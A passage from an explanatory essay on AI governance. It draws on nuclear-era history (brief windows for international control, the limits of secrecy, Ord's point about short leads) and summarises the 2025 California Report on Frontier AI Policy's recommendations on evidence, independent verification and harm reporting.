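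The same period shows that an opportunity for strict controls can be brief. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose research Hatz also reviews, find that leading figures seriously considered giving up national control of the technology between 1944 and 1951. Cold War hostility and excessive secrecy then helped end those discussions. This fits Callander's view that waiting makes controls politically harder to adopt, although here the obstacle was a rival state rather than an entrenched industry.

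Secrecy did not gain much time either. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord infers that a leading AI laboratory could not count on a long head start to finish its safety work, because rivals would learn its main ideas.

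Hatz's review includes only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it leaves out people who examined the comparison and gave up on it. The review shows what the analogy can be used for, but not how often it misleads.

California's government has relied on history more directly. After Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice on overseeing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted, argues that officials should consider evidence from historical cases, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, as well as harms that have already happened, especially when some of the possible harms are irreversible.

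The experts drew their cases from the internet, consumer products and energy. They concluded from the internet that early choices about design and governance can constrain a technology for decades, and from the other two that officials should use companies' expertise but have the companies' safety claims checked independently. They also recommended that officials collect reports of harm after models are released, because agencies might find that their existing powers cover more of the problem than they had assumed. They took no position on any particular bill.
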